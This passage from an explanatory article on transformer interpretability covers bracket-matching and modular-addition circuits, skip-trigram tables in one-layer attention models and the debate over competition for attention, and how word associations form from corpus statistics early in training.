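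Even a model that attends equally to every earlier bracket can solve the task. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and its depth of nesting. The second layer could then add a vector for each opening bracket and subtract the same vector for the bracket that closes it. With r for round brackets, s for square ones and a number for the depth, "( [ ]" gives:

r1 + s2 + r3 − r3 − s2 = r1

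Every matched pair cancels, leaving a round bracket open at depth 1. If several brackets are open, the MLP can pick the deepest. Equal attention produces an average instead of a sum, but a later rescaling step removes the difference. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model with this kind of first layer can, under some further conditions, predict optimally at every length only if matched pairs cancel. Many attention patterns allow this cancellation. The researchers also trained models with attention fixed to be equal, which reached over 99% accuracy.

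Wen and colleagues compared attention patterns across 40 random starts. The average difference between two trained models was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 they measured between random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to provide only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Restricting the architecture can therefore make solutions much more alike.

The models were accurate on short sequences like those in training but did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had evidently not learned a fully general method. Accuracy improved when the researchers added a training penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel.

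### Why one component can mislead

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads from, but not what the OV circuit moves or what the MLP does with it. The pizza networks, which do modular addition, and Wen and colleagues' equal-attention models, which match brackets, both give the same weight to every token they can attend to. A researcher could not tell from the attention patterns alone which task either model performs.

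Weights have the same limitation. Wen and colleagues proved that if a random transformer is large enough, deleting some of its weights can make it closely approximate any given smaller transformer. Two different sets of deletions can produce models that do different things but share an identical weight matrix, so the shared matrix alone isn't enough to identify a model's function. The proof shows that this is possible, but not that it usually happens in trained models. It also doesn't count against Nanda and colleagues' analysis, which followed the calculation from the input vectors to the logits and tested it with ablations.

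### One task, many solutions

Other tasks also have more than one learned solution. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to tell whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the activations of small groups of units from one input into another to find the smallest group that carried the answer. That group contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

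In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) found larger differences between three 12-layer transformers. The models had to follow a chain of links, as in "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Where does Bob live?", but with three steps. The first useful attention head did the same job in all three models, but the rest of their circuits differed greatly. A 12-layer transformer has room for far more alternative circuits than a one-layer transformer.

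*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) addresses this variety by looking for the small part of the internal activity that a task requires and that separately trained models share. In modular addition, the shared part is a rotation that appears when the model groks. This approach could separate the general result from details that depend on the random seed, such as which five frequencies a model uses.

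People can understand the addition algorithm but would not normally use it. To work out 60 + 70 (mod 113), a person adds to get 130, then subtracts 113 to get 17. The transformer never represents 130, and it scores all 113 possible answers at once. The comparison with a clock is also loose, because the neighbours of 0 on the frequency-14 circle are 8 and 105 instead of 1 and 112.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. The underlying mathematics replaces each nonzero number with an exponent, which turns multiplication into addition. With modulus 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A person can check every step of this method, though few people would multiply this way.

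The bracket models are a less clear-cut case. Cancelling matched pairs resembles how a person might cross out each pair and look at what remains. But the resemblance is in the calculation as a whole and would be easy to miss in a picture of the attention weights.

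## One attention layer as a table of word triples

A model trained on ordinary text is harder to check than one trained on modular addition or bracket matching, because researchers know the complete rule for those tasks in advance and nobody has one for ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues trained one-layer attention-only models on general text, including web pages and code. They rewrote each model as a set of tables whose rows and columns are tokens. Researchers can use these tables to find patterns that link a token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token and the next one.

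### Multiplying out the layer

The rewriting uses the components described in the first section, with a letter for each matrix. Below, n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary (about 50,000), m is the length of a residual stream vector, and d is the size of a head.

| Matrix | Size | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| E | m × n | turns a token into its vector (embedding) |
| Q and K | d × m | turn a vector into a query and a key |
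| V | d × m | turns an attended vector into a shorter value vector |
| O | m × d | turns the value back into a vector for the residual stream |
| U | n × m | turns the final vector into logits (unembedding) |
| A | positions × positions | holds one head's attention weights |

A token t enters as a list of n numbers, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, so E t is simply that token's vector. Elhage and colleagues leave out position vectors and the rescaling steps. The vector at position i after the attention layer is then:

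E tᵢ + sum over heads and positions j of Aᵢⱼ · O V E tⱼ

Multiplying by U gives the logits. Because everything in this expression is a sum, U can go inside it:

logits at i = (U E) tᵢ + sum over heads and positions j of Aᵢⱼ · (U O V E) tⱼ

This step is called path expansion because each term corresponds to one route through the model from an input token to the logits. For "The dog chased the", the logits at the final "the" are the sum of a direct contribution from that "the" and a weighted contribution from each of the four tokens through each head.

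The direct path, U E, is an n-by-n table. Its entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is the amount that a current token "Barack" adds to the logit of "Obama". A transformer with no layers consists only of this table, so it can at best store how likely each token is to follow the current one. In a one-layer model, the heads store some of this information and the direct path stores the rest.

Each head also has two tables of the same size. U O V E is its full OV circuit: the effect of attending to a token on the logit of every possible next token. The head's attention weights come from its full QK circuit:

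attention score of j, seen from i = tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) tⱼ

Softmax turns these scores into the weights in A. (The usual division by √d only changes the scale.)

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately by imagining that the model is run twice. The first run records the attention weights, and the second reuses them. The QK circuit matters only for the first run and the OV circuit only for the second.

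### Reading off the triples

A skip-trigram is a pattern "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B change the score of the next token C. To find one, a researcher picks an earlier token, looks in the QK table for current tokens that attend to it strongly, and looks in the OV table for next tokens that the earlier token makes more likely.

Transformer Circuits Thread, the series that published the paper, also published automatically generated lists of large entries. In its *Attention heads dump (n_head=32, d_head=128)*, one head of a 32-head model has high QK scores from "asked", "told" and "Sir" back to "Dr". Its OV entries for "Dr" are 138 for "Dr", 84 for "doctor", 67 for "Mr" and 65 for "Mrs". So if "Dr" has appeared earlier in a news story and the current token is "asked", the head makes another "Dr" much more likely and "Mr" somewhat more likely.

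Elhage and colleagues give examples from several kinds of text. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a reader's notes on their paper, spells out the example with "perfect".

| Earlier token | Current token | More likely next token | Source of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | are, looks, is, provides | perfect, super, absolute, pure | repetition of a word or a similar one |
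| Israel | K | nes | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |
| Ralph | R | alph | a name that the tokenizer has split |
| lambda | a backslash in a formula | lambda | LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics |

The "Ralph" pattern comes from how the text is split into tokens. "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it becomes "R" followed by "alph". Some heads partly specialise in attending from the first fragment of a name to the complete name and predicting the rest. This is close to what an induction head does in a two-layer model, but it depends on a stored link between "R" and "Ralph".

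The "Israel" entry only makes "nes" more likely after "K", although it looks like a fact about the world. A person who knew that fact could also say that the Knesset passes laws, but the entry on its own can only help predict the next token.

### Ten heads that copy

Most of the examples are copying, in which a token makes itself more likely to occur again. The QK circuit makes a head attend to an earlier token mainly from places where that token could plausibly come next, so an earlier "perfect" becomes more likely after "looks" but not after every word. This restriction does not depend on the meaning of the sentence. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives an invented example, "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot", where simple copying favours "dog" over "day" because "dog" often follows "hot" and has already occurred.

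Elhage and colleagues wanted to measure copying without inspecting billions of entries, and used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a table M is a combination of tokens v that M only stretches or reverses, so that M v = λ v, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. Here is an invented OV table for four tokens, with attended tokens as columns and next tokens as rows:

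| | cat | dog | cats | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| cats | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| dogs | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The head maps the combination (1, 1, −1, −1), singular minus plural, to (5, 5, −5, −5), so its eigenvalue is 5. The other three eigenvalues are 1. The head therefore copies grammatical number much more strongly than individual words. If it copied only individual words, all four eigenvalues would be equal.

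A random table has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In a model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 had mostly positive eigenvalues and counted them as copying heads. They came to the same view by reading the tables by hand.

They also explain that the measure doesn't prove copying, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues even when attending to some token makes that token less likely. Suppose attending to X changes the logits of X and Y by −1 and +2, and attending to Y changes them by −3 and +4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but attending to X lowers X's logit. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also considered looking at the diagonal directly and counting how often a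 token raises its own logit more than any other. Both alternatives pointed to copying too, but the researchers did not regard any of the three measures as a full definition of it.

Ten out of twelve is therefore good evidence that these heads mainly copy. We can't conclude much about concepts from it, because a head could get this result by copying tokens one at a time, copying whole groups, or doing some of both.

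### Keep in mind, keep at bay

The first section mentioned that a head which favours both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also favour the two wrong pairings. The reason is that one head stores its triples as a product of two factors, one from each circuit:

effect of A … B C = (attention from B to A) × (effect of A on C)

No factor depends on B and C together. Suppose that "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and that "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to the logit of "bay" when it has full attention. The head then contributes:

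| | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| keep … at | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

After "at", the head wrongly favours "mind" over "bay". Raising the effect on "bay" from 2 to 6 would correct the second row but spoil the first. Changing the attention weights would only scale a row up or down. The head would contribute nothing to "keep in bay" only if "in" did not attend to "keep" or if "keep" had no effect on "bay". The first change would also remove the head's contribution to "keep in mind", and the second its contribution to "keep at bay", both of which the model should predict.

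The complete model can do better than this head. The direct path can store that "at bay" is a common pair and "at mind" a rare one, and a second head could attend to "keep" only from "at" and raise only "bay". But a model with 12 heads can't dedicate a head to every such phrase. Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted combinations in the tables and called them bugs, although they think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall. They did not measure how much the bugs increased prediction error.

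These bugs help show how the head represents phrases. A person who knows the idiom "keep at bay" treats it as a unit with its own meaning, but the head has only a link from "at" to "keep" and a link from "keep" to "bay".

### Attention is limited, so triples interact

The paper describes one-layer attention-only models as an ensemble of word-pair and skip-trigram models. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is mathematically false. The weights in each row of A sum to 1, so when a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others. The effect of a triple therefore depends on what else is in the text.

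Shlegeris's example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. That letter is T when the first two are AC or BD, and F when they are AD or BC. This rule is an exclusive-or, and neither of the first two letters helps alone, because each occurs once with T and once with F.

Adding up skip-trigrams can't solve it. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F when the current token is Q, and let q be the amount that Q contributes itself. The four strings require:

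a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding those in the second line gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, which is a contradiction.

One layer with two heads solves the task easily. In head 1, B has a very high attention score, C and D have middling scores, and A and Q have very low ones. Attending to B has no effect on the logits, attending to C favours T, and attending to D favours F. When B is present, it gets nearly all the attention, so the head contributes almost nothing. When A is present instead, the attention goes to C or D. In head 2, A and B swap roles, attending to C favours F, and attending to D favours T.

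| First three letters | Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C, favours T | A, no effect | T |
| ADQ | D, favours F | A, no effect | F |
| BCQ | B, no effect | C, favours F | F |
| BDQ | B, no effect | D, favours T | T |

In the OV table, B looks irrelevant to head 1 because it changes no logit, but it takes attention away from C and D. Shlegeris suggests how this might occur in a real model. A head might link related nouns in news articles but need to stay inactive in computer code. It could do so by attending strongly to words typical of Python code and producing no output from them. A researcher who read the head's noun triples from the tables would not notice that their effect is suppressed in code.

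Christopher Olah, the corresponding author of the 2021 paper, replied that he understands this behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared them to proteins, which can block one another from binding even though each has its own binding strength. Olah called the example clarifying and wrote that he had known skip-trigrams compete for attention but had not realised this could result. He also said that "independent" in the paper referred to the separate heads and did not mean that triples within a head don't affect one another.

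The paper and Shlegeris agree on the mathematics. A footnote in the paper already said that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, and the tables, together with softmax, are enough to compute every prediction. But the paper also said that a reader can "simply read off" skip-trigrams, and Shlegeris is right that this goes too far. The effect of a single table entry also depends on the other earlier tokens. Recording the attention weights hides this dependence, because tokens compete for attention in the step that the second run skips.

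How much competition matters in trained language models is less clear. Shlegeris mentions an informal attempt to test this, which found that pairs and triples describe a model somewhat but not excellently. He also concludes that researchers should study a model's parts together with its training text. Olah accepts that training text helps, but worries about explanations that hold only for a narrow range of text. He once studied arithmetic in language models using only arithmetic expressions, and the patterns he found did not hold on the full range of text, where the same components often did other things.

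Even with competition, one layer has limits. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, proved limits for a task called function composition. For example, a model is given lists of each person's manager and each person's home town, and has to say where Ana's manager lives. It must look up the manager first, then look up that person's home town. In the proof described in the first section, Sanford and colleagues counted the bits of numerical precision in the model, which left open whether extremely precise numbers could make up for a missing layer. Kozachinskiy showed that they can't for function composition. With a given number of parameters, a one-layer model fails once the lists are long enough, however precise its numbers are.

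### Finding the name that occurs once

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a more language-like example. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, or the person who receives something. Adhikari reduced the task to sequences of six tokens: a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, a second marker, and the name that has occurred only once. With six names there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences, so the entire corpus is 360 tokens long. The model trained on all of it at every step.

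A one-layer model with one head assigned about 50% probability to each of the two names, so it had learned that the answer was one of them but not which one. With two heads, the model reached 100% accuracy.

To see how, Adhikari separated the contributions that the two heads make at the second marker. If Mary is the right answer, one head contributes roughly "Mary + John", the sum of the two names' vectors. The other contributes roughly "Mary − John". Added together:

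(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The wrong name cancels out. Adhikari calls the heads additive and contrastive, and the eigenvalues of their OV circuits support this description. The additive head's eigenvalues are all positive, as in a copying head, while the contrastive head has a mixture of positive and negative ones. The division is imperfect because the contrastive head's output also contains some of the sum.

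The additive head attends to the two opening names by position. It attended to the same positions when Adhikari replaced all six name vectors with their average, which made the names indistinguishable. The contrastive head gives about half its attention to the third name, which repeats one of the opening two. Adhikari reports that most of the rest goes to the opening name that is not repeated, and infers that the head combines position with context.

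That can only be true on average. In one layer, the key for each name contains only that name and its position, and the query always comes from the same marker. So for a given pair of opening names, the ratio of attention on the first to attention on the second is the same whichever of them comes third. The third name can change only the total attention left for both. This is the same competition as in Shlegeris's example, and it can produce different averages for the two kinds of sequence without any comparison of names.

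Adhikari presents the result as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument, since skip-trigrams can't solve the task. That claim is true if a triple ignores position. If a triple can depend on position, a table can solve the task by adding 1 to the logits of the names in first and second place and subtracting 1 from the logit of the name in third place. The name that occurs once then scores 1, and the others score 0. So the perfect accuracy does not by itself show that the model does more than a table can. When Adhikari trained the same design without position vectors, accuracy fell to about 70%.

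The circuit is much simpler than the one Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model trained on natural text. In GPT-2 small, information passes through several classes of heads in successive steps, while in the one-layer model both heads read the input directly and their outputs add up. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task needs because those models learn many tasks at once. The difference between the tasks explains the gap at least as well, because names can be almost anywhere in real sentences and a rule tied to the first, second and third positions would fail.

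The small model also has not learned what an indirect object is. Its sequences contain no verbs and no act of giving, and "the name that occurs once" describes everything it does. Because it was trained on all 60 sequences, there were no new ones to test it on.

### A compressed Chinese room

Elhage and colleagues ask whether they fully understand their one-layer models, and answer with the comparison to a large database mentioned in the first section. They also call the model "a compressed Chinese room" that leaves the researcher with "a giant pile of cards". In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle argues that following the instructions does not amount to understanding the language.

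With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each full OV table has 2.5 billion entries. These tables can also be misread. An entry may be zero in one head because another head already captures the pattern, so a zero doesn't prove that the model lacks it. QK scores for different current tokens also can't be compared directly, because softmax uses only the differences between scores for the same current token.

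"Compressed" matters more for the question of concepts, because a head of size 128 passes everything through 128 numbers. Its OV table can therefore be written as the product of a 50,000 × 128 table and a 128 × 50,000 table, which together hold 12.8 million numbers, about 1/200 of the entries in the full table. This means the head cannot give 50,000 tokens completely unrelated effects. Many tokens have to share directions, and tokens that share a direction have related effects.

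Elhage and colleagues hoped that a suitable way of breaking down the matrices would reveal such a list. Researchers have since tried several ways of doing this for attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into components, and measures how much of an attention score each component explains and how much is left over. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread rewrites each score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the attended position. Another approach from the same thread trained a layer of many simple heads to imitate an existing model's attention layer, and people could interpret some of those heads. All three methods are meant to replace entries for tokens with entries for something more general.

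### Do groups of tokens amount to classes?

The published lists for the 32-head model already contain groups. Most entries concern punctuation, spacing and line breaks, but some attended tokens raise the logits of a recognisable set of others:

| Attended token | Some of the other tokens it makes more likely | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Dr | doctor, Mr, Mrs, Professor, medicine, patient | titles, and medicine |
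| 2018 | 2019, 2020, 2017, 2016 | nearby years |
| – (a dash with a space before it) | colour, favour, centre, grey | British spelling |
| dont | cant, Im, i | informal writing without apostrophes or capitals |
| was (with no space before it) | from, of, his, into, had | no space before them either |

These groups are classes as the first section defines them, sets of tokens that occur in similar contexts. They also pass a weak form of the test of effect, since each entry is by definition a change in a logit. But a person would group the tokens differently. "Dr" is linked to both other titles and hospitals, which are different ideas that share a word. "2018" also raises the logits of "Trump" and the beginning of a web address, probably because they are all common in web pages from the same years. The group for "was" isn't based on meaning.

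British spelling is the most interesting case because several different tokens make it more likely. In the same head, a dash raises "colour", an opening single quotation mark raises "centre" and "colour", and a closing double quotation mark followed by a full stop raises "behaviour". All three are habits of British punctuation. If they act through a shared direction in the head, that direction would track something like "this text is British", which no single token expresses. The effect is small, since the dash adds only 19 to the logit of "colour", compared with 96 to its own. Nobody has reported removing such a direction to see whether the model's spelling changes. The lists also include only the top 20 outputs for each token, so they don't show how many British spellings the head fails to raise.

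The evidence that one-layer models learn grammatical classes such as plurals is weaker than it can seem from the literature. Elhage and colleagues mention plural words as an example of what an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue might contain, but they do not report finding such an eigenvector in their one-layer models. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps predict the right pronoun or verb form. They say the models in the paper did not have such heads.

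Even if an OV table grouped plurals cleanly, the group would contain only single tokens. The table has an entry for "hungry" and could have a similar one for "starving", but it has none for "her tummy rumbled". In that phrase, "tummy" and "rumbled" contribute separately to the logit of "eat". Given equal attention, they would add the same amounts in a sentence about a tummy ache and a thunderstorm that rumbled outside.

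## How word similarity arises from counts in children's stories

The tables of a one-layer model link "Dr" to "Mr" and "2018" to "2019", but they don't show how training forms such groups. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains this for the early part of training. It proves that an attention-only transformer begins by storing three statistics of its corpus that a person could compute by counting: which token follows which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which tokens share a context.

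The model is simpler than the ones Elhage and colleagues studied. Each layer has one attention head, and the residual stream has a separate slot for every token in the vocabulary, so the model needs no embedding. Apart from a short list of weights for position, every weight is therefore in a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to tokens.

### Counting by hand

A small example corpus has four sentences: "the cat ran. the dog ran. the cat sat. the dog sat." The text wraps around, so the first "the" follows the last full stop and every token has a neighbor on each side. The corpus has 16 tokens and a vocabulary of six.

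The first statistic, the bigram mapping, measures how often token j comes directly after token i:

B(i, j) = P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i) / n

Here P(i) is token i's share of the corpus, P(j | i) is the share of i's occurrences that j directly follows, and n is the size of the vocabulary. The subtracted term is what the first term would equal if all n tokens were equally likely to come next. For example, "the" makes up 4 of the 16 tokens and "cat" follows it half the time, so B(the, cat) is 1/4 × 1/2 − 1/4 × 1/6 = 0.083. In the full table, the rows are current tokens and the columns are next tokens:

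| | the | cat | dog | ran | sat | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.042 | 0.083 | 0.083 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| cat | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.042 | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| dog | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.042 | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| ran | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.104 |
| sat | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.104 |
| full stop | 0.208 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 | −0.042 |

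The interchangeability mapping compares two columns of this table:

Σ(i, j) = sum over all tokens k of B(k, i) × B(k, j)

Two tokens get a high score if they tend to follow the same tokens. The next table shows how much each preceding token k contributes to the scores of two token pairs.

| Preceding token | cat and dog | cat and ran |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.00694 | −0.00347 |
| cat | 0.00043 | −0.00087 |
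| dog | 0.00043 | −0.00087 |
| ran | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |
| sat | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |
| full stop | 0.00174 | 0.00174 |
| Total | 0.0104 | −0.0026 |

"Ran" and "sat" score 0.0078. The two nouns are therefore similar to each other, as are the two verbs, while a noun and a verb are dissimilar. The corpus does not label which words are nouns. The separation comes mostly from "the", which precedes both nouns and neither verb.

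The context mapping looks further back. It measures how much of the text before token i consists of token j:

Φ(i, j) = average over all positions t of [1 if the token at t + 1 is i, otherwise 0] × [share of the first t tokens that are j] − μ(j)

If "fish" is the eleventh token of a story and one of the ten tokens before it is "pond", that occurrence of "fish" adds 1/10 to the sum for the pair. The last term, μ(j), is the average of the first part over every i, so that a word such as "the", which comes before everything, doesn't score highly just because it is common. This statistic barely distinguishes words in the four-sentence corpus, because over a long stretch every word has much the same mixture of words before it. In real stories, by contrast, "pond" comes before "fish" far more often than before "truck".

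### How training turns counts into weights

In the simplest version of the proof, all the weights start at zero, so the model gives all six tokens the same probability, 1/6, whatever the input. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gap between what came next in the corpus and what the model predicted. Each time "cat" follows "the", it contributes 1 − 1/6 to the entry for that pair in the output matrix and −1/6 to each of the other five entries in the row for "the". The average of these contributions over the corpus is exactly B. After one step, the output matrix is B multiplied by the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

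The other matrices are still zero at that point. Corrections to the value matrix have to pass back through the output matrix, which held only zeros during the first step, so the value matrix starts to change at the second. Corrections to the attention weights have to pass back through both, and they start at the third. With s for the number of steps and η for the learning rate, Im and colleagues proved these approximations:

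| Weights | What they do | Approximate value early in training |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | turns the final vector into logits | s η × B |
| Value matrix | sets what an attended token adds to the stream | ½ s(s − 1) η² × Φᵀ Bᵀ |
| Attention matrix | sets which tokens attend to which | c η⁴ × Q |
| Position weights | set how attention depends on distance | c η⁴ × Δ |

(The number c is zero for the first two steps, 2 at the third, and eventually grows like s⁴/8.)

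Interchangeability comes from the product of the value and output matrices, not from either matrix alone. This product, the model's OV circuit, is Φᵀ Bᵀ times B, or Φᵀ Σ. Attending to "pond" first favours the tokens that tend to come after "pond", such as "fish", and then the tokens that are interchangeable with those. The model could therefore make "duck" more likely after "pond" even if the two words never occurred in the same story, provided that "duck" and "fish" follow the same words. The same process also makes "truck" more likely, because it follows "the" and "big", as "fish" does.

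The attention matrix combines the same ingredients. Let G = Σ Φ, so that G(i, j) is high if j tends to come before i or before words like i. At position t of a training text, with x for the tokens, the score for an earlier position j is:

q(t, j) = [G(xₜ₊₁, xⱼ) − average of G(xₜ₊₁, xₖ) over positions k up to t] / t

Q adds up these scores for each pair of current and earlier tokens and divides by the number of positions in the corpus. Δ does the same for each distance between positions. A token comes to attend to whatever helps predict the tokens that usually follow it. This suggests how a skip-trigram "A … B C" could start to form, with B attending to A because A often comes before the C that follows B.

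### The test on TinyStories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on part of TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories. They kept the 3,000 most common words and punctuation marks and discarded every story that contained anything else. They used 65,536 of the remaining stories and cut each to 201 tokens, which gave about 13 million tokens. They computed the predicted matrices from the first batch of 2,048 stories.

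They compared the predicted and learned matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two matrices differ only in scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest value at any checkpoint in 100 epochs was 0.9995 for the attention matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. When they used a vocabulary of 10,000 word fragments instead of 3,000 words and trained for ten epochs, the lowest value was 0.9979.

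With a learning rate ten times higher, the model moved further from its starting point, but all the similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. After 100 epochs the model still generated poor stories, although its loss had fallen from 8.00 (equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words) to 5.35 (about 210 words).

To test whether this model used the predicted patterns, Im and colleagues removed them from one matrix at a time and remeasured the loss.

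| Pattern removed from | Loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5.35 |
| the attention matrix of one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| the value matrix of one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| the output matrix | 8.29 |

Removing the bigram pattern from the output matrix made the model do worse than random guessing. The context pattern in the value matrices also mattered. Removing the predicted attention pattern changed almost nothing, as the theory implies, because the attention weights grow last and are still tiny. So at this stage, nearly all of the model's predictive ability comes from the current word and averages over the preceding text, and very little comes from attending to some words more than others.

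The researchers also listed the 30 words most strongly linked to a given word under each statistic and published a selection:

| Statistic | Word | Some of the linked words |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | red | ball, car, dress, balloon, truck, apples |
| Interchangeability | they | she, he, it, lily, timmy, tom |
| Interchangeability | happy | sad, excited, scared, proud, angry, curious |
| Interchangeability | wanted | saw, had, asked, went, loved, ran |
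| Context | fish | pond, lake, water, catch, sea, boat |
| Context | birds | tree, nest, sky, flew, park, tweety |

The researchers computed these lists from the corpus, not from the trained weights, so the lists bear on the model only because the corpus statistics closely match the weights. They also picked the examples to show recognisable groups. Even so, the statistics group words differently. Interchangeability yields parts of speech and narrower classes such as words for feelings, while context yields something more like a topic, with "nest", "sky" and "flew" all grouped with birds.

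### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers much less training than the experiment. For three layers, 200-token inputs and the lower learning rate, its bounds allow about five steps, while one epoch of the experiment has 32. The experiment found a match over the remaining epochs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens and weights that start at zero or extremely close to it. The four-sentence corpus is too small to meet the vocabulary requirement, although the result for the first step holds for it exactly.

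The number of layers is a smaller problem for conclusions about one-layer models. The general theorem allows any depth up to a quarter of the square root of the input length, or three layers for 200 tokens. It predicts that all layers have the same weights early in training. A separate proof for one layer gives the same formulas and holds for about ten training steps at these settings. These results are good reason to expect a one-layer model to start the same way, but the published match comes from a three-layer model.

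Im and colleagues also looked for the statistics in Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters that has MLPs and several attention heads per layer. They fed it one token at a time, recorded which tokens produced similar vectors, and compared the result with predictions from 100,000 samples of web text. Early in training, the agreement was very strong for the token vectors in every layer and for attention in every layer except the first. It then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers, as the model learned things that fixed associations between tokens can't express. A second web corpus gave very similar results. Leaving out the MLP's output made little difference except in the first layer, which suggests that early in training the MLPs serve much the same function as the value matrices.

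This comparison is less direct than the one on TinyStories. It shows that similarities between tokens in Pythia resemble the predicted ones, but it doesn't test how Pythia handles a word in a sentence, because each input was a single token.

### The company a word keeps

Decades before transformers, Harris (1954) argued in *Distributional Structure* that words that differ more in meaning also tend to differ more in distribution, which he defined as the sum of all the environments in which a word occurs. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except those that use one to explain the other, so Harris counted them as synonyms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some environments but not sentences about having one's eyes examined, so they differ in meaning. Two words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes, as "cat" and "ran" do in the four-sentence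 corpus. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the "oculist" example, held that nobody could establish such a general link between distribution and meaning.

The British linguist J. R. Firth expressed a similar idea in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Language Log's *Back to Bacon* calls this the implicit slogan of language-model research. Textbooks usually cite Firth and Harris together, but *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) stresses that the two linguists' theories differed. Harris wanted to describe a language entirely by the relative positions of its parts, while Firth also considered the wider setting in which people speak.

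Neural networks made the idea practical, and Jeffrey Elman had already found word classes in a small recurrent network in 1990. The best-known later method is word2vec, which learns a vector for each word and another for each context word, and adjusts them until words that occur near each other have vectors with a high product. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that if the vectors are long enough, the best solution is a table of counts in disguise:

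word vector · context vector = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] − log k

P(w, c) is the probability of finding word w with context c, and k is a setting of the training method. The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. In the four-sentence corpus, "the" comes directly before "cat" in 1/8 of all positions, whereas chance would give 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, so the fraction is 4. Levy and Goldberg also used a version of the table without training a network, and it did better than word2vec on two tests of word similarity and one of two tests of analogy. They mention that verbs follow determiners such as "the" much less often than chance would predict, which is also what separates "cat" from "ran".

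Im and colleagues extend this line of work to transformers, but with a different baseline for the counts. Word2vec compares each pair with chance, which largely cancels out how common the words are, whereas B compares each pair with an even guess among all tokens, so common words dominate. In the published list for "they", for example, "she" ranks above "they" itself. With a vocabulary of 3,000, B(the, j) is positive only if word j follows "the" more than once in 3,000 times, so very rare nouns and very rare verbs both get negative entries everywhere. At this stage they look alike, regardless of the words that appear around them.

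*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the idea from single preceding words to whole contexts. It starts from a table of contexts and the words that follow them, subtracts averages, and finds the main directions in which the table varies. It reports that trained networks organise their vectors along these directions, and that some of the directions correspond to categories such as noun and verb.

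### Beginnings of concepts or summaries of usage

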